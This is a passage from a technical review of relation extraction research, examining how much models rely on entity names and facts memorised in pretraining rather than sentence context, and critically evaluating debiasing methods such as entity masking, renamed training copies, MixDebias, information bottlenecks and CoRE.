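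The names-only score probably collapsed more because type cues became less useful than because the entities themselves changed. Brody, Wu and Benton (2021), in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, had models rank sentences by similarity to five examples of a relation and counted how many of the top 50 were right. For relations with distinctive entity types, such as a star's constellation, a RoBERTa model was right 99% of the time. For spouse it was right 51% of the time, and most of its errors were sentences about mothers. Few relations in the FewRel training set share entity types, so a model can learn to tell them apart by type alone. Type is much less useful for telling apart relations among drugs, diseases and symptoms, and BERT also has weaker representations of their names.

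Some training on text from the new field helps a great deal. Gao and colleagues' best model fell from 88.3% accuracy on Wikipedia to 56.3% on biomedical text. When they moved ten of the biomedical relations (1,000 sentences) into the training set, its accuracy rose to 72.3%, recovering half of the loss, although the test relations had presumably changed slightly. Remembered facts can't explain the gain if the remaining relations were still new to the model.

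Training data in which entity types reveal little may also transfer better. *CORE* (Borchert et al., 2023) introduced a few-shot dataset of relations between companies and other business entities, where a single name can refer to a firm, a product or a brand. On TACRED, models trained on CORE scored on average 21% below the best models trained on TACRED itself, and models trained on FewRel scored 38% below. This fits the idea that models learn to rely on type cues in ways that don't transfer. But CORE, like TACRED, includes pronouns and common nouns as arguments, which could explain the result equally well.

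### A control for names and labels

Existing transfer tests control for names or for label definitions, but not for both. Peng and colleagues controlled for names with context-only input, and Airola and colleagues did something similar in 2008 by replacing every protein name with a placeholder. Dai and colleagues tried to partly control for label definitions by putting the annotation guide, which defines each relation, in the model's prompt. This improved accuracy on the other dataset by roughly 10%, but the fine-tuned model still scored more than 40 points lower on that dataset than on the one it was trained on. A written guide probably can't convey all the habits of a dataset's annotators, so label mismatch may still explain part of the remaining gap.

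A full control would combine relabelling with replacing the names. Annotators would relabel a sample of the second dataset by the rules of the first, and researchers would score two models on it under both the old and the new labels. One model would train and test on ordinary sentences, and the other on sentences with type placeholders instead of names. The rise in score after relabelling would measure the label mismatch. If the score of the model with names still fell more between datasets than that of the model with placeholders, the difference would be due to names. Any drop common to both models would come from the text itself.

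Relabelling NYT would probably remove much of the apparent failure on place of birth. Without relabelling, the 25-point gap on NYT between the NYT-trained and TACREV-trained LLaMA models can't count as evidence that the TACREV-trained model relies on names, because it loses some of those points by answering according to the sentence.

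## Prompted large language models and facts learned in pretraining

A large language model can extract relations without training on a benchmark. The prompt contains the list of relations, the text and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model writes the answer. Arzt and colleagues tested LLaMA this way, without fine-tuning. Because there is no labelled training set, researchers cannot sort the test triples into seen and unseen ones.

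The model may still be able to predict the relation without using the sentence, because it may have learned the fact in pretraining. Thousands of web pages, for example, state that Bill Gates founded Microsoft. The pretraining data probably also includes many of the test texts, since DocRED's documents come from Wikipedia. If someone posted the dataset on a public site, the pretraining data may even include the test texts with their labels, which is called benchmark contamination. On NYT, recalling the facts is almost as useful as having the labels, because the labels come from Freebase.

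Looking up triples can't show which facts a model learned in pretraining, because many companies keep their pretraining text secret, the same fact can be worded in many ways, and a model doesn't retain everything in that text. Researchers instead test models on text that contradicts a fact they learned, on names they can have learned little about, or on facts from after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's pretraining text ends.

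### Passages that contradict a known answer

The idea of giving a model text that contradicts facts it has memorized comes from question answering. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer is a name and replaced that name throughout the accompanying passage. In one example, the passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

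Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then computed the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer, and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. Other answers count towards neither.

One study fine-tuned T5, a text-generating model, on real search questions. On new questions, its memorization ratio was 27.1% when the answer had also occurred in the training questions and 1.5% when it had not. Most of the reliance on memory therefore came from the labelled data, as with seen triples in relation extraction. As model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio for seen answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%. The ratio for unseen answers also rose in the largest models, which the labelled data can't easily explain.

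### A known pair in a sentence about something else

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, adapted the design to relation extraction using Re-TACRED:

1. Ask the model how two entities are related without showing it a sentence, and keep the pair if the answer matches the dataset's label.
2. Draw another sentence whose arguments have the same types but a different relation.
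3. Put the known pair into that sentence and ask again.

Wang and colleagues' paper on the causal view of entity bias gives an example of this kind of conflict. Given the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and the options founder and visitor, GPT-3.5 answered founder, although the sentence supports only visitor. In the conflict test, founder would count toward p_o and visitor toward p_s.

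Here the relation learned in pretraining is at least true. The problem is worse when the text contradicts what the model learned. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a text that called Elon Musk the owner and CEO of Twitter, it named Jack Dorsey, who was CEO when its training data ended.

The table gives the percentages on the altered Re-TACRED examples for a plain prompt without worked examples. Both models are now several generations old.

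| | Known relation (p_o) | Relation in the sentence (p_s) | Memorization ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 21.5 | 73.9 | 22.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 67.6 | 15.3 | 81.6 | 12.8 |

The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because each model was tested only on the pairs it had got right without a sentence. That filter also keeps pairs the model knows nothing about. If one argument is a religion, a model can pick the religion relation from the types alone. A model that always answers no_relation would also pass the filter on every pair with that label, and because it would give the same answer to the altered sentence, it would appear to be repeating a memorised fact. Wang and colleagues dropped all no_relation pairs when they reused the data. I therefore read Llama 2's 81.6% as a sign that it mostly ignored the sentence, but I wouldn't conclude that it remembered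 the facts.

Changing the wording of the prompt had a modest effect. Zhou and colleagues presented the text as a statement by someone called Bob and asked for the relation in Bob's opinion. Combined with an instruction to read the text, this lowered GPT-3.5's memorization ratio from 22.5% to 15.9%. Adding up to 16 worked examples with altered facts to the plain prompt lowered Llama 2's ratio much more, from 81.6% to 16.2%.

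The known relation is always the wrong answer in this test, so Llama 2 may have partly learned from the examples to avoid its first guess. Zhou and colleagues found that altered examples don't hurt GPT-3.5 on ordinary passages, but they tested this only for question answering.

They also tested questions that the retrieved documents didn't answer, which resemble the no_relation case. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" for only 30.6% of these. The Bob wording and the instruction raised this to 87.8%. There were only about fifty such questions, on recent news, but the size of the change suggests that a plain prompt can badly understate how well a model can keep to the text.

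### Blurring a name with similar ones

Wang and colleagues tried to weaken the link between particular names and a relation while keeping what a name reveals about its type. They start from a formula in causal inference:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) P(E)

X is the text, E the entities and Y the relation. The formula averages the prediction over possible entities, so that no single pair of names determines it. With three people (Gates, Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs) and three companies (Microsoft, Google, Meta), only one of the nine combinations pairs a founder with the company he founded. If a model gave founder a probability of 0.9 for that pair and 0.1 for each of the other eight, the equally weighted average would be (0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.19, and the prediction would be visitor.

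Wang and colleagues do the averaging at the input, so they don't have to run the model on every combination. A model like RoBERTa first turns each token into a vector. For each token in a name, they find the three tokens with the closest vectors. During training they replace the token's vector with a random point in the region enclosed by its own vector and those three, and at test time they use the region's centre. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on TACRED.

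| Treatment of names | TACRED | EntRED (replaced names) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Hidden behind mask tokens | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Swapped for random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Blurred | 70.8 | 68.0 |

Blurring recovers nearly two thirds of the points lost by replacing names and barely lowers the score on the original names. Mensah and colleagues got a similar gain when they repeated the experiment with RoBERTa on their own replaced names (61.5 to 67.5). With LUKE, the gain was only one point, and the score on the original names fell by 2.5 points.

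The method is cruder than the example of the three founders suggests. RoBERTa has no vector for a whole entity, so the procedure blends "Gates" with tokens that have nearby embeddings, which may not be the surnames of other founders.

Users can't change the vectors of a closed model, so Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that works through the prompt. They replace each name with a placeholder and ask the model for two similar entities. They then state in the prompt that the subject can be any of, for example, Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs, and that the object can be any of Google, Microsoft and Meta. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "visitor".

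On the altered Re-TACRED set, the method had an F1 of 71.8 and a memorization ratio up to 17.6 points below that of the best alternative prompt. When Wang and colleagues removed the definitions and kept only the placeholders, the memorization ratio fell to zero, but F1 fell to 37.9. A low ratio by itself is therefore weak evidence of good extraction, because the ratio ignores every answer that is neither the known relation nor the stated one.

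The order of the names in the definitions also mattered. The ratio rose significantly when the original person and company were at the same position in their lists, presumably because the model could match them up again.

### Counterfactual documents

*Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze, 2024) alters whole documents from Re-DocRED. It replaces an entity only with another from the dataset that has a similar type, plays similar roles in triples and occurs in similar contexts. This avoids nonsensical statements, such as a person being born in an animal species. At least 70% of a document's triples must change.

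In one example, a text about the album The Eminem Show becomes a text about London Calling, which it attributes to Marilyn Manson. A model extracted a single as part of the album from the original text but missed the corresponding triple in the new one.

The model was RoBERTa-large, trained on labelled documents, so this isn't a test of prompting. Modarressi and colleagues measured consistency, the share of correctly extracted triples that the model still extracts after the replacement.

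| Training documents | F1 on Re-DocRED | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 68.6 |
| Altered | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Both | 76.3 | 88.3 |

Modarressi and colleagues conclude that more than 30% of the correct output rested on entity and factual biases. That is probably too high, because only 45 of the 50 altered triples they checked by hand were evident from the new text, so even a perfect reader would reach about 90%. The models trained on altered documents came close to that, about 20 points above the ordinary model.

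Even the 20 points don't measure pretraining knowledge alone, because replacing the names also breaks links learned from the labelled documents, as in Meng and colleagues' experiment. Their replacement names were more obscure, whereas the new names here come from the same dataset, so many are probably familiar.

*MemLLM* (2024) later fine-tuned a larger, text-generating model, Mistral-7B, partly on the altered documents. In initial tests, learning to give counterfactual answers had made the model more robust against its pretrained knowledge.

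### Rare and invented names

A model has no stored facts about an invented name for the text to contradict, but the name must still show what kind of entity it refers to. Performance can suffer when it doesn't, as when GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 37.9 with bare placeholders. "Marrow Logistics" would be a fair substitute for a company's name, but a random string of letters would not.

Rare names are easier to collect, but putting them into real documents, as Meng and colleagues did, can make the text harder to follow.

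*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic sentences that contain enough evidence for the right label whatever the name. If a prediction changes when only the name changes, the name must have caused the change. The framework wasn't built for relation extraction, but its sentences are similar to the templates that Taillé and colleagues suggested. A drawback of templates is that they tend to state a relation more plainly than real text does.

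### Facts from after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised an event that happened after its pretraining text ended, but a new document can repeat an older fact that the model may have learned. *ANCHOR-RE* (2026) tests a biomedical extraction system on 100 articles published in 2026, which yield 3,890 candidate pairs. One author checked 500 of the extracted relations by hand.

Such a check measures only precision, since nobody labelled the relations the system missed. It is also a weak test for stored knowledge, because a 2026 article may well mention that a long-established drug treats a common disease, and a system that answered from memory would get that right.

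Newer documents can also be easier. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) compared several models' accuracy at extracting predefined fields from news documents, 33 published before the models' training cutoffs and 27 published after. No model did worse on the newer documents. The paper takes this as evidence that earlier exposure hadn't inflated the results, but it also notes that the newer documents were mostly uniform articles from major outlets. Their easier text could have offset any advantage that memory gave the models on the older documents.

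*Beyond Known Facts* (2026) compares a set of facts dated 2026 with one for 2022 from YAGO, a public knowledge graph. It matches the two sets more carefully, resampling both so that they have similar mixes of relations and similar spreads of dates over the year. The extraction system prompts a language model for facts, asks it to describe each relation it found, and maps these relations onto a fixed list. The paper's hypothesis is that the system will do worse on the 2026 facts because it can't have memorised them. Because the sets are matched, a gap couldn't come from one year having easier relations. Tests like this go out of date quickly, though, since the next model's pretraining text may include them.

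### Whether a model has read the test set

When the pretraining text isn't available, the simplest check for contamination is to ask the model to reproduce the dataset. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the first examples of several benchmarks. It reproduced CoNLL-2003, a named-entity recognition dataset, including the test split and annotation errors such as China labelled as a person. For ACE05, it gave the right format and plausible document identifiers, but the example didn't exist. Sainz and colleagues call this kind of result suspicious because the model must have read something about the dataset.

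*LLMs in the Loop* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could identify the dataset a record came from. The model named the source correctly for 94% of the records from CoNLL-2003 and 4% of those from MasakhaNER 2.0, a dataset in African languages. The 94% probably overstates contamination, because CoNLL-2003 is the most famous named-entity recognition dataset and a model shown a labelled news sentence from the 1990s might simply guess it.

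No such check on TACRED, DocRED or NYT appears to have been published, so the risk has to be judged from where the data is stored. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-based Relation Extraction* (2024) obtained TACRED under licence from the Linguistic Data Consortium, and built Re-TACRED by running public code on the licensed original. A web crawler is less likely to pick up a licensed dataset than one like CoNLL-2003, which people have uploaded to GitHub many times. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) makes a similar argument for BioRED, which is stored on a file server in a specialised format. Both arguments apply only to the original copy, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people soon copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and derived datasets.

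TACRED's annotation errors could provide a better check of whether a prompted model has seen the dataset's labels. If a model often gives the wrong labels that Stoica and colleagues corrected, it has probably seen them, provided the check excludes errors that a model could guess from the entity names or types.

Low scores are weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen a test set. Menotti and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, documents from DocRED and asked for the relations between all pairs of entities, without worked examples. Its precision was nearly 20% and its F1 was 8%, which implies that it found about one labelled triple in twenty. On Re-DocRED its F1 was about 6%. GPT-4.1 was clearly not reciting the answers. But GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had scored several times higher with worked examples in Meng and colleagues' test, so the prompt and output format probably limited GPT-4.1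 much more than its knowledge did.

### What to expect of newer models

No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of 2026 on relation extraction with altered or invented names. The results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are older models, can't be assumed to hold for them. Zhou and colleagues compared four sizes of InstructGPT on questions with altered passages. On questions that a model could answer from memory, larger models switched to the passage's answer more often. But the largest model could give 2,773 of the original answers from memory and the smallest 121, so across all the questions the larger models repeated more original answers.

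Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect that facts learned in pretraining cause less trouble in relation extraction. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a conflict between the text and a model's memory has little effect on tasks that need little knowledge, and a much larger effect on tasks that need a lot. Labelling a relation that a sentence states outright should need little. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites some studies in which models mostly follow memory and others in which they mostly follow the text. In one of them, models readily followed a coherent text when it was the only evidence, as a single sentence usually is in relation extraction, but favoured their memory when the evidence was mixed.

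Document-level extraction is more worrying, because the model often has to combine several statements. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could combine false premises with what they already knew. The models often ignored the premise, and sometimes followed it so closely that they failed to use other knowledge they needed. Suppose an altered document says that Riddarhuset is in Stockholm and that Stockholm is the capital of Peru. The right triple is (Riddarhuset, country, Peru). To find it, a model has to ignore its knowledge that Stockholm is in Sweden but still use its knowledge that a country's capital is in that country.

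## Methods that reduce reliance on names

A method that makes a model rely less on names should raise its score on altered names and lower its score on the original test by whatever the shortcut contributed there. The sizes of these changes are therefore evidence about both the shortcut and the method. Researchers have tried changing the model's input, its training, and its output after training.

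Nearly all of these methods are for models trained on labelled examples, and such models still do well against prompted ones. Christou and Tsoumakas (*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, 2026) fine-tuned small language models for relation extraction and compared them with large commercial models that received only a short prompt. A model with half a billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.83 on general benchmarks, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A trained RoBERTa classifier also beat both commercial models. Part of this lead may come from shortcuts, because the trained models learned from the same benchmarks that supplied the test sentences.

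### Replacing names with types

Entity masking replaces each name with a placeholder for its type, in training and at test time. The model never receives a name, so changing the name can't change its answer. Wang and colleagues tested masking on TACRED and on EntRED, their version of the TACRED test set with replaced names. IRE, the RoBERTa classifier by Zhou and Chen, scored 60.9 on TACRED and 61.3 on EntRED when it received only types. With names and types it scored 74.6 and 49.3, so masking lowered its score by about 14 points on TACRED and raised it by 12 on EntRED.

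Other experiments differ widely in how much performance models lose without names. The table gives F1 on TACRED for models that received either names without type labels or type labels without names.

| Experiment | Model | Names | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | BERT | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Zhou and Chen | BERT-base | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Zhou and Chen | RoBERTa-large | 70.7 | 60.9 |
| Mensah and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 70.8 | 62.0 |
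| Mensah and colleagues | LUKE | 71.1 | 63.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | LUKE | 72.7 | 72.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | LUKE | 72.7 | 44.9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from which language model was used. BERT loses nothing when placeholders replace the names, while RoBERTa loses 9 or 10 points. RoBERTa handles new tokens such as the placeholders badly. In another of Zhou and Chen's results, it scored 74.6 when ordinary punctuation and words such as "person" marked the names and types, but 71.0 when new tokens carried the same information. The choice hardly mattered for BERT. Replacing a name with a placeholder probably lowers scores more than adding a marker beside it.

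Most of the drop in RoBERTa's score when names are masked remains on TACRED examples whose names never occur in training, so memorised names can explain only a small part of it. On these examples, RoBERTa scored 69.4 with names masked and 78.7 with names and types. The gap is 9 points, compared with 14 on the full test set, though this comparison is rough.

LUKE has three different scores with types, and two of them look wrong. The 2022 figure of 72.3 probably doesn't measure masking, because the 2023 paper gives the same score for a version of LUKE that receives both names and types. The 44.9 is also a poor measure of how much names contribute. Even the small CNN in Peng and colleagues' experiment scored 59.1 from types and context, so if LUKE scored 14 points lower with the same information, it probably failed to learn from the placeholders.

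The BERT results are the best evidence of how much TACRED scores depend on names. They suggest that replacing names with entity types barely lowers scores if the model handles the placeholders well.

Typed markers keep the entity's name and add its type. They helped LUKE on EntRED, but IRE already receives types and still fell to 49.3, so adding types doesn't stop a model from using names.

### Random words in place of names

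Entity Noising, by Lee and colleagues, replaces names with nonsense in some training sentences and keeps the relation labels the same. For example, "James teaches at MIT, which is located in Cambridge" might become "knifeolin teaches at untoviescts, which is located in feed28oping". If a name has l tokens, its replacement has l tokens with probability 0.4, and l − 1 or l + 1 with probability 0.3 each, so that a system cannot recognise a name by its length.

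The method uses a noised sentence only 10% of the time on NYT and 5% on WebNLG. Over 300 passes through the NYT training set, a system is therefore trained on each sentence about 270 times with its real names, so it can still easily memorise the triples. The table gives F1 for TPLinker.

| Test set | Without noising | With noising |
|---|---|---|
| NYT, original | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| NYT, rearranged | 64.7 | 64.5 |
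| NYT, rearranged, unseen triples | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| NYT, replaced names | 30.0 | 42.9 |
| WebNLG, original | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| WebNLG, rearranged | 69.1 | 69.7 |
| WebNLG, rearranged, unseen triples | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| WebNLG, replaced names | 50.1 | 63.0 |

The 13-point gains are on the test sets with replaced names, and many of the replacements are implausible. Training on nonsense names probably taught TPLinker to accept odd strings as entities. Its recall on the replaced NYT set rose from 22.6% to 34.7%, which is consistent with this explanation.

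The rearranged sets contain real names, so they better test whether the system uses the context more. On NYT, noising slightly lowered the overall score of all three systems and raised their scores on unseen triples by only 0.4 to 1.7 points. On WebNLG, the unseen scores rose by 4.3 to 6.4 points. Each gain is close to the standard error for that small group, and the gains are not independent because all three systems were tested on the same sentences. WebNLG's training set is about a tenth the size of NYT's, and a small training set may benefit more from extra variety.

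### Pretraining with hidden names

Peng and colleagues change what the model learns before it meets the labelled data. They linked names in Wikipedia sentences to Wikidata and treated two sentences as a matching pair if their entities have the same relation there. For example, a sentence about Elon Musk founding SpaceX matches one that calls Bill Gates a co-founder of Microsoft. The training loss rewards similar vectors for matching sentences:

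L = −log [ e^(a·b) / (e^(a·b) + Σᵢ e^(a·nᵢ)) ]

Here a and b are the vectors of the two matching sentences, nᵢ are the vectors of sentences with other relations, and the dot product measures similarity. With three non-matching sentences and all dot products at 0, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the matching pair's dot product rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, the fraction is 7.39/10.39 and the loss falls to 0.34. A second loss continues to train the model to predict hidden words, as in BERT's pretraining, so that it keeps its general knowledge of language.

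A model could lower this loss by memorising that SpaceX and Microsoft are companies with well-known founders. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues hide each name with probability 0.7. If the draws are independent, both names are hidden in 49% of sentences and both are visible in 9%. Hiding every name would keep the model from learning to recognise types. The table shows the effect on TACRED; "pretrained" means BERT after this extra training.

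| Share of training data | Input | BERT | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Names and context | 21.1 | 48.5 |
| | Context only | 16.7 | 39.3 |
| | Names only | 22.0 | 35.0 |
| 10% | Names and context | 57.9 | 63.3 |
| | Context only | 44.6 | 51.5 |
| | Names only | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 100% | Names and context | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| | Context only | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| | Names only | 46.6 | 45.0 |

With all the training data, the pretraining raises the context-only score by 2.3 points and lowers the names-only score by 1.6. These changes are consistent with a shift from names to context, but they are small. With 1% of the data, both scores rise a lot, so the pretraining also helps the model use names. Peng and colleagues intended this because they wanted the model to learn entity types.

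The few-shot test on biomedical text is better evidence that the pretraining improved the model's use of context. The pretraining raised accuracy by 5.1 points with full input, 6.2 with context only and 1.9 with names only, so nearly all of the gain must come from the context.

The experiments don't show that hiding the names caused these gains. Peng and colleagues tried hiding 30% and 70% of names and chose 70%, but they don't report scores for 30% or for a version with all names visible. They also didn't test the model on sentences with replaced names.

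### Training on renamed copies

Two methods give the model each training example twice, once with the original names and once with others of the same type, and penalise it when the two answers differ. EVRT, by Meng and colleagues, does this for whole documents. Its loss has four terms:

L = L_original + L_renamed + α L_vectors + β L_predictions

L_original and L_renamed are the ordinary classification losses on the two documents, which share the same labels. L_vectors is the squared distance between the model's vectors for the same pair of entities in each document. L_predictions measures how far apart the predicted probabilities of each relation are for the two documents. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

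With EVRT, the best system's F1 rose from 57.0 to 68.9 on the renamed version of Re-DocRED and fell from 79.3 to 77.5 on the original. On DocRED, it rose from 49.9 to 57.8 on the renamed version and fell from 63.9 to 62.2 on the original.

Most of the gain comes from using renamed documents, and it matters little which of the three terms uses them. For the BERT version of the same system, F1 on renamed Re-DocRED was 51.2 without EVRT and 62.8 with all four terms. Adding only L_renamed gave 62.1, only L_vectors 61.1, and only L_predictions 61.8.

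The test favours EVRT in one respect, because Meng and colleagues used the same procedure to choose the names for training and testing, although they kept the two sets separate. A system trained with EVRT has already seen obscure Wikidata entries and cities paired with unrelated countries, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that procedure. Checking this would require documents renamed by a different method.

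Meng and colleagues also tried the idea with prompted models. They added a renamed copy of each example document to the prompt and told the model to base its answers on the context. With three examples, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose from 23.1 to 25.1 on the renamed documents and from 32.4 to 34.3 on the originals. The gap between the two barely changed (9.3 points before and 9.2 after), so the longer prompt mostly improved overall performance. With one example, the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 5.3.

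### MixDebias, term by term

MixDebias, by He and colleagues, combines renamed copies with a change in how much each training example counts. Its loss for one example is:

L = −(1 − (P − λP_context)) log P + (β/2) [KL(P_all ‖ P_renamed) + KL(P_renamed ‖ P_all)]

A method by He and colleagues gives a training example less weight when the model's answer seems to depend heavily on the entity names. The ordinary loss for an example is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives the correct label. The method estimates the dependence on names as P − λP_context, where P_context is the probability that the model gives the same label when it receives only the context.

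Suppose P is 0.9 and λ is 0.2, the value that worked best. If the context alone gives the label a probability of only 0.2, the weight is 1 − (0.9 − 0.04) = 0.14. If the context alone gives the label a probability of 0.9, the weight is 1 − (0.9 − 0.18) = 0.28. The second example counts twice as much in training because its context supports the label without the names.

The second part of the loss compares the probabilities the model gives all labels on the original sentence (P_all) and on a copy with other names (P_renamed). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the original sentence and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 on the copy, the divergence is 0.91 in one direction and 1.08 in the other. The loss multiplies their average, 1.00, by β. The model can reduce this penalty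 by giving the same answer to both sentences, and the first part of the loss pushes that answer towards the correct label.

He et al. compared MixDebias with other training methods on TACRED and on DREB, their test set with names chosen to reveal little about the relation. The table gives F1 scores.

| | LUKE, TACRED | LUKE, DREB | IRE, TACRED | IRE, DREB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.82 | 44.40 | 71.27 | 50.94 |
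| Debiased focal loss | 65.04 | 48.48 | 65.72 | 56.28 |
| Product of experts | 63.32 | 47.63 | 64.72 | 54.67 |
| MixDebias, reweighting only | 69.68 | 45.77 | 71.33 | 52.60 |
| MixDebias, renamed copies only | 69.66 | 62.06 | 71.92 | 70.21 |
| MixDebias | 69.93 | 62.44 | 71.99 | 70.02 |

Debiased focal loss and product of experts both use a second model that receives only the names. They reduce the influence of training examples that the second model gets right, which lowers the TACRED score by 5 to 8 points. In many of those examples the sentence also states the relation, so these methods also reduce what the main model can learn from context.

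Almost all of MixDebias's gain comes from the renamed copies. Without them, LUKE scores 45.77 on DREB, about one point above ordinary training. Without the reweighting, it scores 62.06, within half a point of the full method.

MixDebias trains on copies whose names come from the TACRED training set, while DREB takes its names from Wikidata, so the model hasn't trained on the test names. The test still favours MixDebias somewhat, because the copies and DREB both replace names with others of the same type, and the loss trains the model to ignore that kind of change.

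In Mensah and colleagues' experiments, however, training LUKE with substituted names lowered its F1 from 71.1 to 66.6 on the original names and from 63.8 to 60.3 on replaced ones. One possible reason renaming worked better in MixDebias and EVRT is that they always keep the original sentence beside the renamed copy and connect the two. If substitution only swaps the names, a model may learn from many sentences in which the new names fit badly, without the original sentences for comparison.

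### Adding noise to name vectors

Mensah and colleagues leave the words alone and blur the vectors that represent the names. Their method, a variational information bottleneck, limits how much a vector can reveal about a name by adding random noise and penalising whatever sets that name apart. For each token of a name, a small network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in every dimension, and the method draws a random vector z from the normal distribution they define. The penalty in each dimension is:

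½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every name, the penalty is zero, and z contains nothing about which name it came from because all names have the same distribution. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, z identifies the name much more precisely and the penalty is 3.8. Since encoding information about a name increases the penalty, the model should keep only what helps it classify relations.

The method then mixes z with the token's original vector x, giving (1 − β)x + βz, and leaves all other words unchanged. (This β is unrelated to the one in MixDebias.) With β = 0.5, the setting that worked best, half of the mixture is still the original name vector, so the method weakens the identity of a name without removing it. The table gives F1 on the original test sets and on versions with replaced names.

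| | TACRED | Replaced | REFinD | Replaced | BioRED | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 71.1 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| LUKE with bottleneck | 70.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| RoBERTa | 70.8 | 61.5 | 75.1 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa with bottleneck | 70.7 | 67.2 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 63.0 | 52.5 |

On TACRED, the bottleneck recovers between a third and two thirds of the points lost when names are replaced, and it lowers the score on the original names by less than one point. For RoBERTa, it does about as well as blurring each name with similar tokens, which scored 67.5 on the replaced names.

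The BioRED results have a different explanation, because RoBERTa gained about 5 points on both versions and the gap between them widened slightly, from 9.8 to 10.5. Noise in training often helps a model that has few examples, which would raise both scores without making the model rely less on names. RoBERTa's BioRED scores also vary by 2 to 4 points between runs.

Mensah and colleagues interpret the variance σ² as a measure of how much the model relies on context, with low variance meaning that it relies on the name. For LUKE on REFinD, the share of examples with the lowest variance rose from 4.6% to 13.2% after the names were replaced. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that high variance means the model knows little about an entity, since the new names should be less familiar. Low-variance examples are mostly job titles and high-variance ones are mostly founding dates, so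 the variance may largely reflect the type of entity. One could test their interpretation by changing names in both groups and comparing how often the predictions change.

### Subtracting the names-only answer

CoRE, by Wang and colleagues in 2022, needs no new training. It runs a finished model on the full sentence and again with every word except the two names blanked out. It also uses the model's output for a completely blank input, which reflects how common each label was in training. The model's output is a score for each label, and CoRE combines the three outputs:

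final = full − λ₁ (names only) − λ₂ (blank)

Suppose a model learned in training that Anna Berg was born in Turin, and the test sentence states that Berg has lived in Turin since 2015. The numbers below are invented, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2.

| | born_in | lives_in | no_relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Names only | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Blank | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
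| Final | 1.76 | 2.26 | −0.40 |

The subtraction corrects the model's first choice from born_in to lives_in. CoRE helps here because the names suggest the wrong relation, but it can hurt when the names agree with the sentence. Suppose another test sentence calls Berg a native of Turin, and the full scores are 3.4 for born_in, 2.7 for lives_in and 0.3 for no_relation. The model correctly chooses born_in, but the same subtraction gives 2.16 for born_in and 2.36 for lives_in, so CoRE changes the correct answer to a wrong one.

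Wang and colleagues search between −2 and 2 for the values of λ₁ and λ₂ that give the best F1 on the validation set. When entity types are available, they also rule out relations that don't fit them. On TACRED, CoRE raised LUKE's micro F1 from 72.7 to 74.6 and its macro F1 from 58.8 to 61.7. Leaving out the names-only term reduced the macro F1 to 59.5, and leaving out the blank term reduced it to 60.8. The type restriction gives LUKE information it otherwise lacks, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it separately. When He and colleagues applied CoRE to LUKE, LUKE's micro F1 on TACRED fell slightly, from 70.82 to 70.04.

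### How the filtered test favours CoRE

The largest gains are on a filtered version of TACRED, where Wang and colleagues kept only the test examples that a model gets wrong when given only the entity names. On this set, CoRE raised LUKE's macro F1 from 51.9 to 69.3 and IRE's from 56.4 to 73.6.

CoRE subtracts the same names-only prediction that is used to filter the set. In every example that remains, the label predicted from the names is wrong, so a positive λ₁ always lowers that label's score more than the correct label's. Of the two sentences about Anna Berg, the filter would keep the one whose prediction CoRE corrects and remove the one whose prediction it makes wrong. CoRE would then be right on the only sentence left, even though it gets one of the original two right, the same as the model without it.

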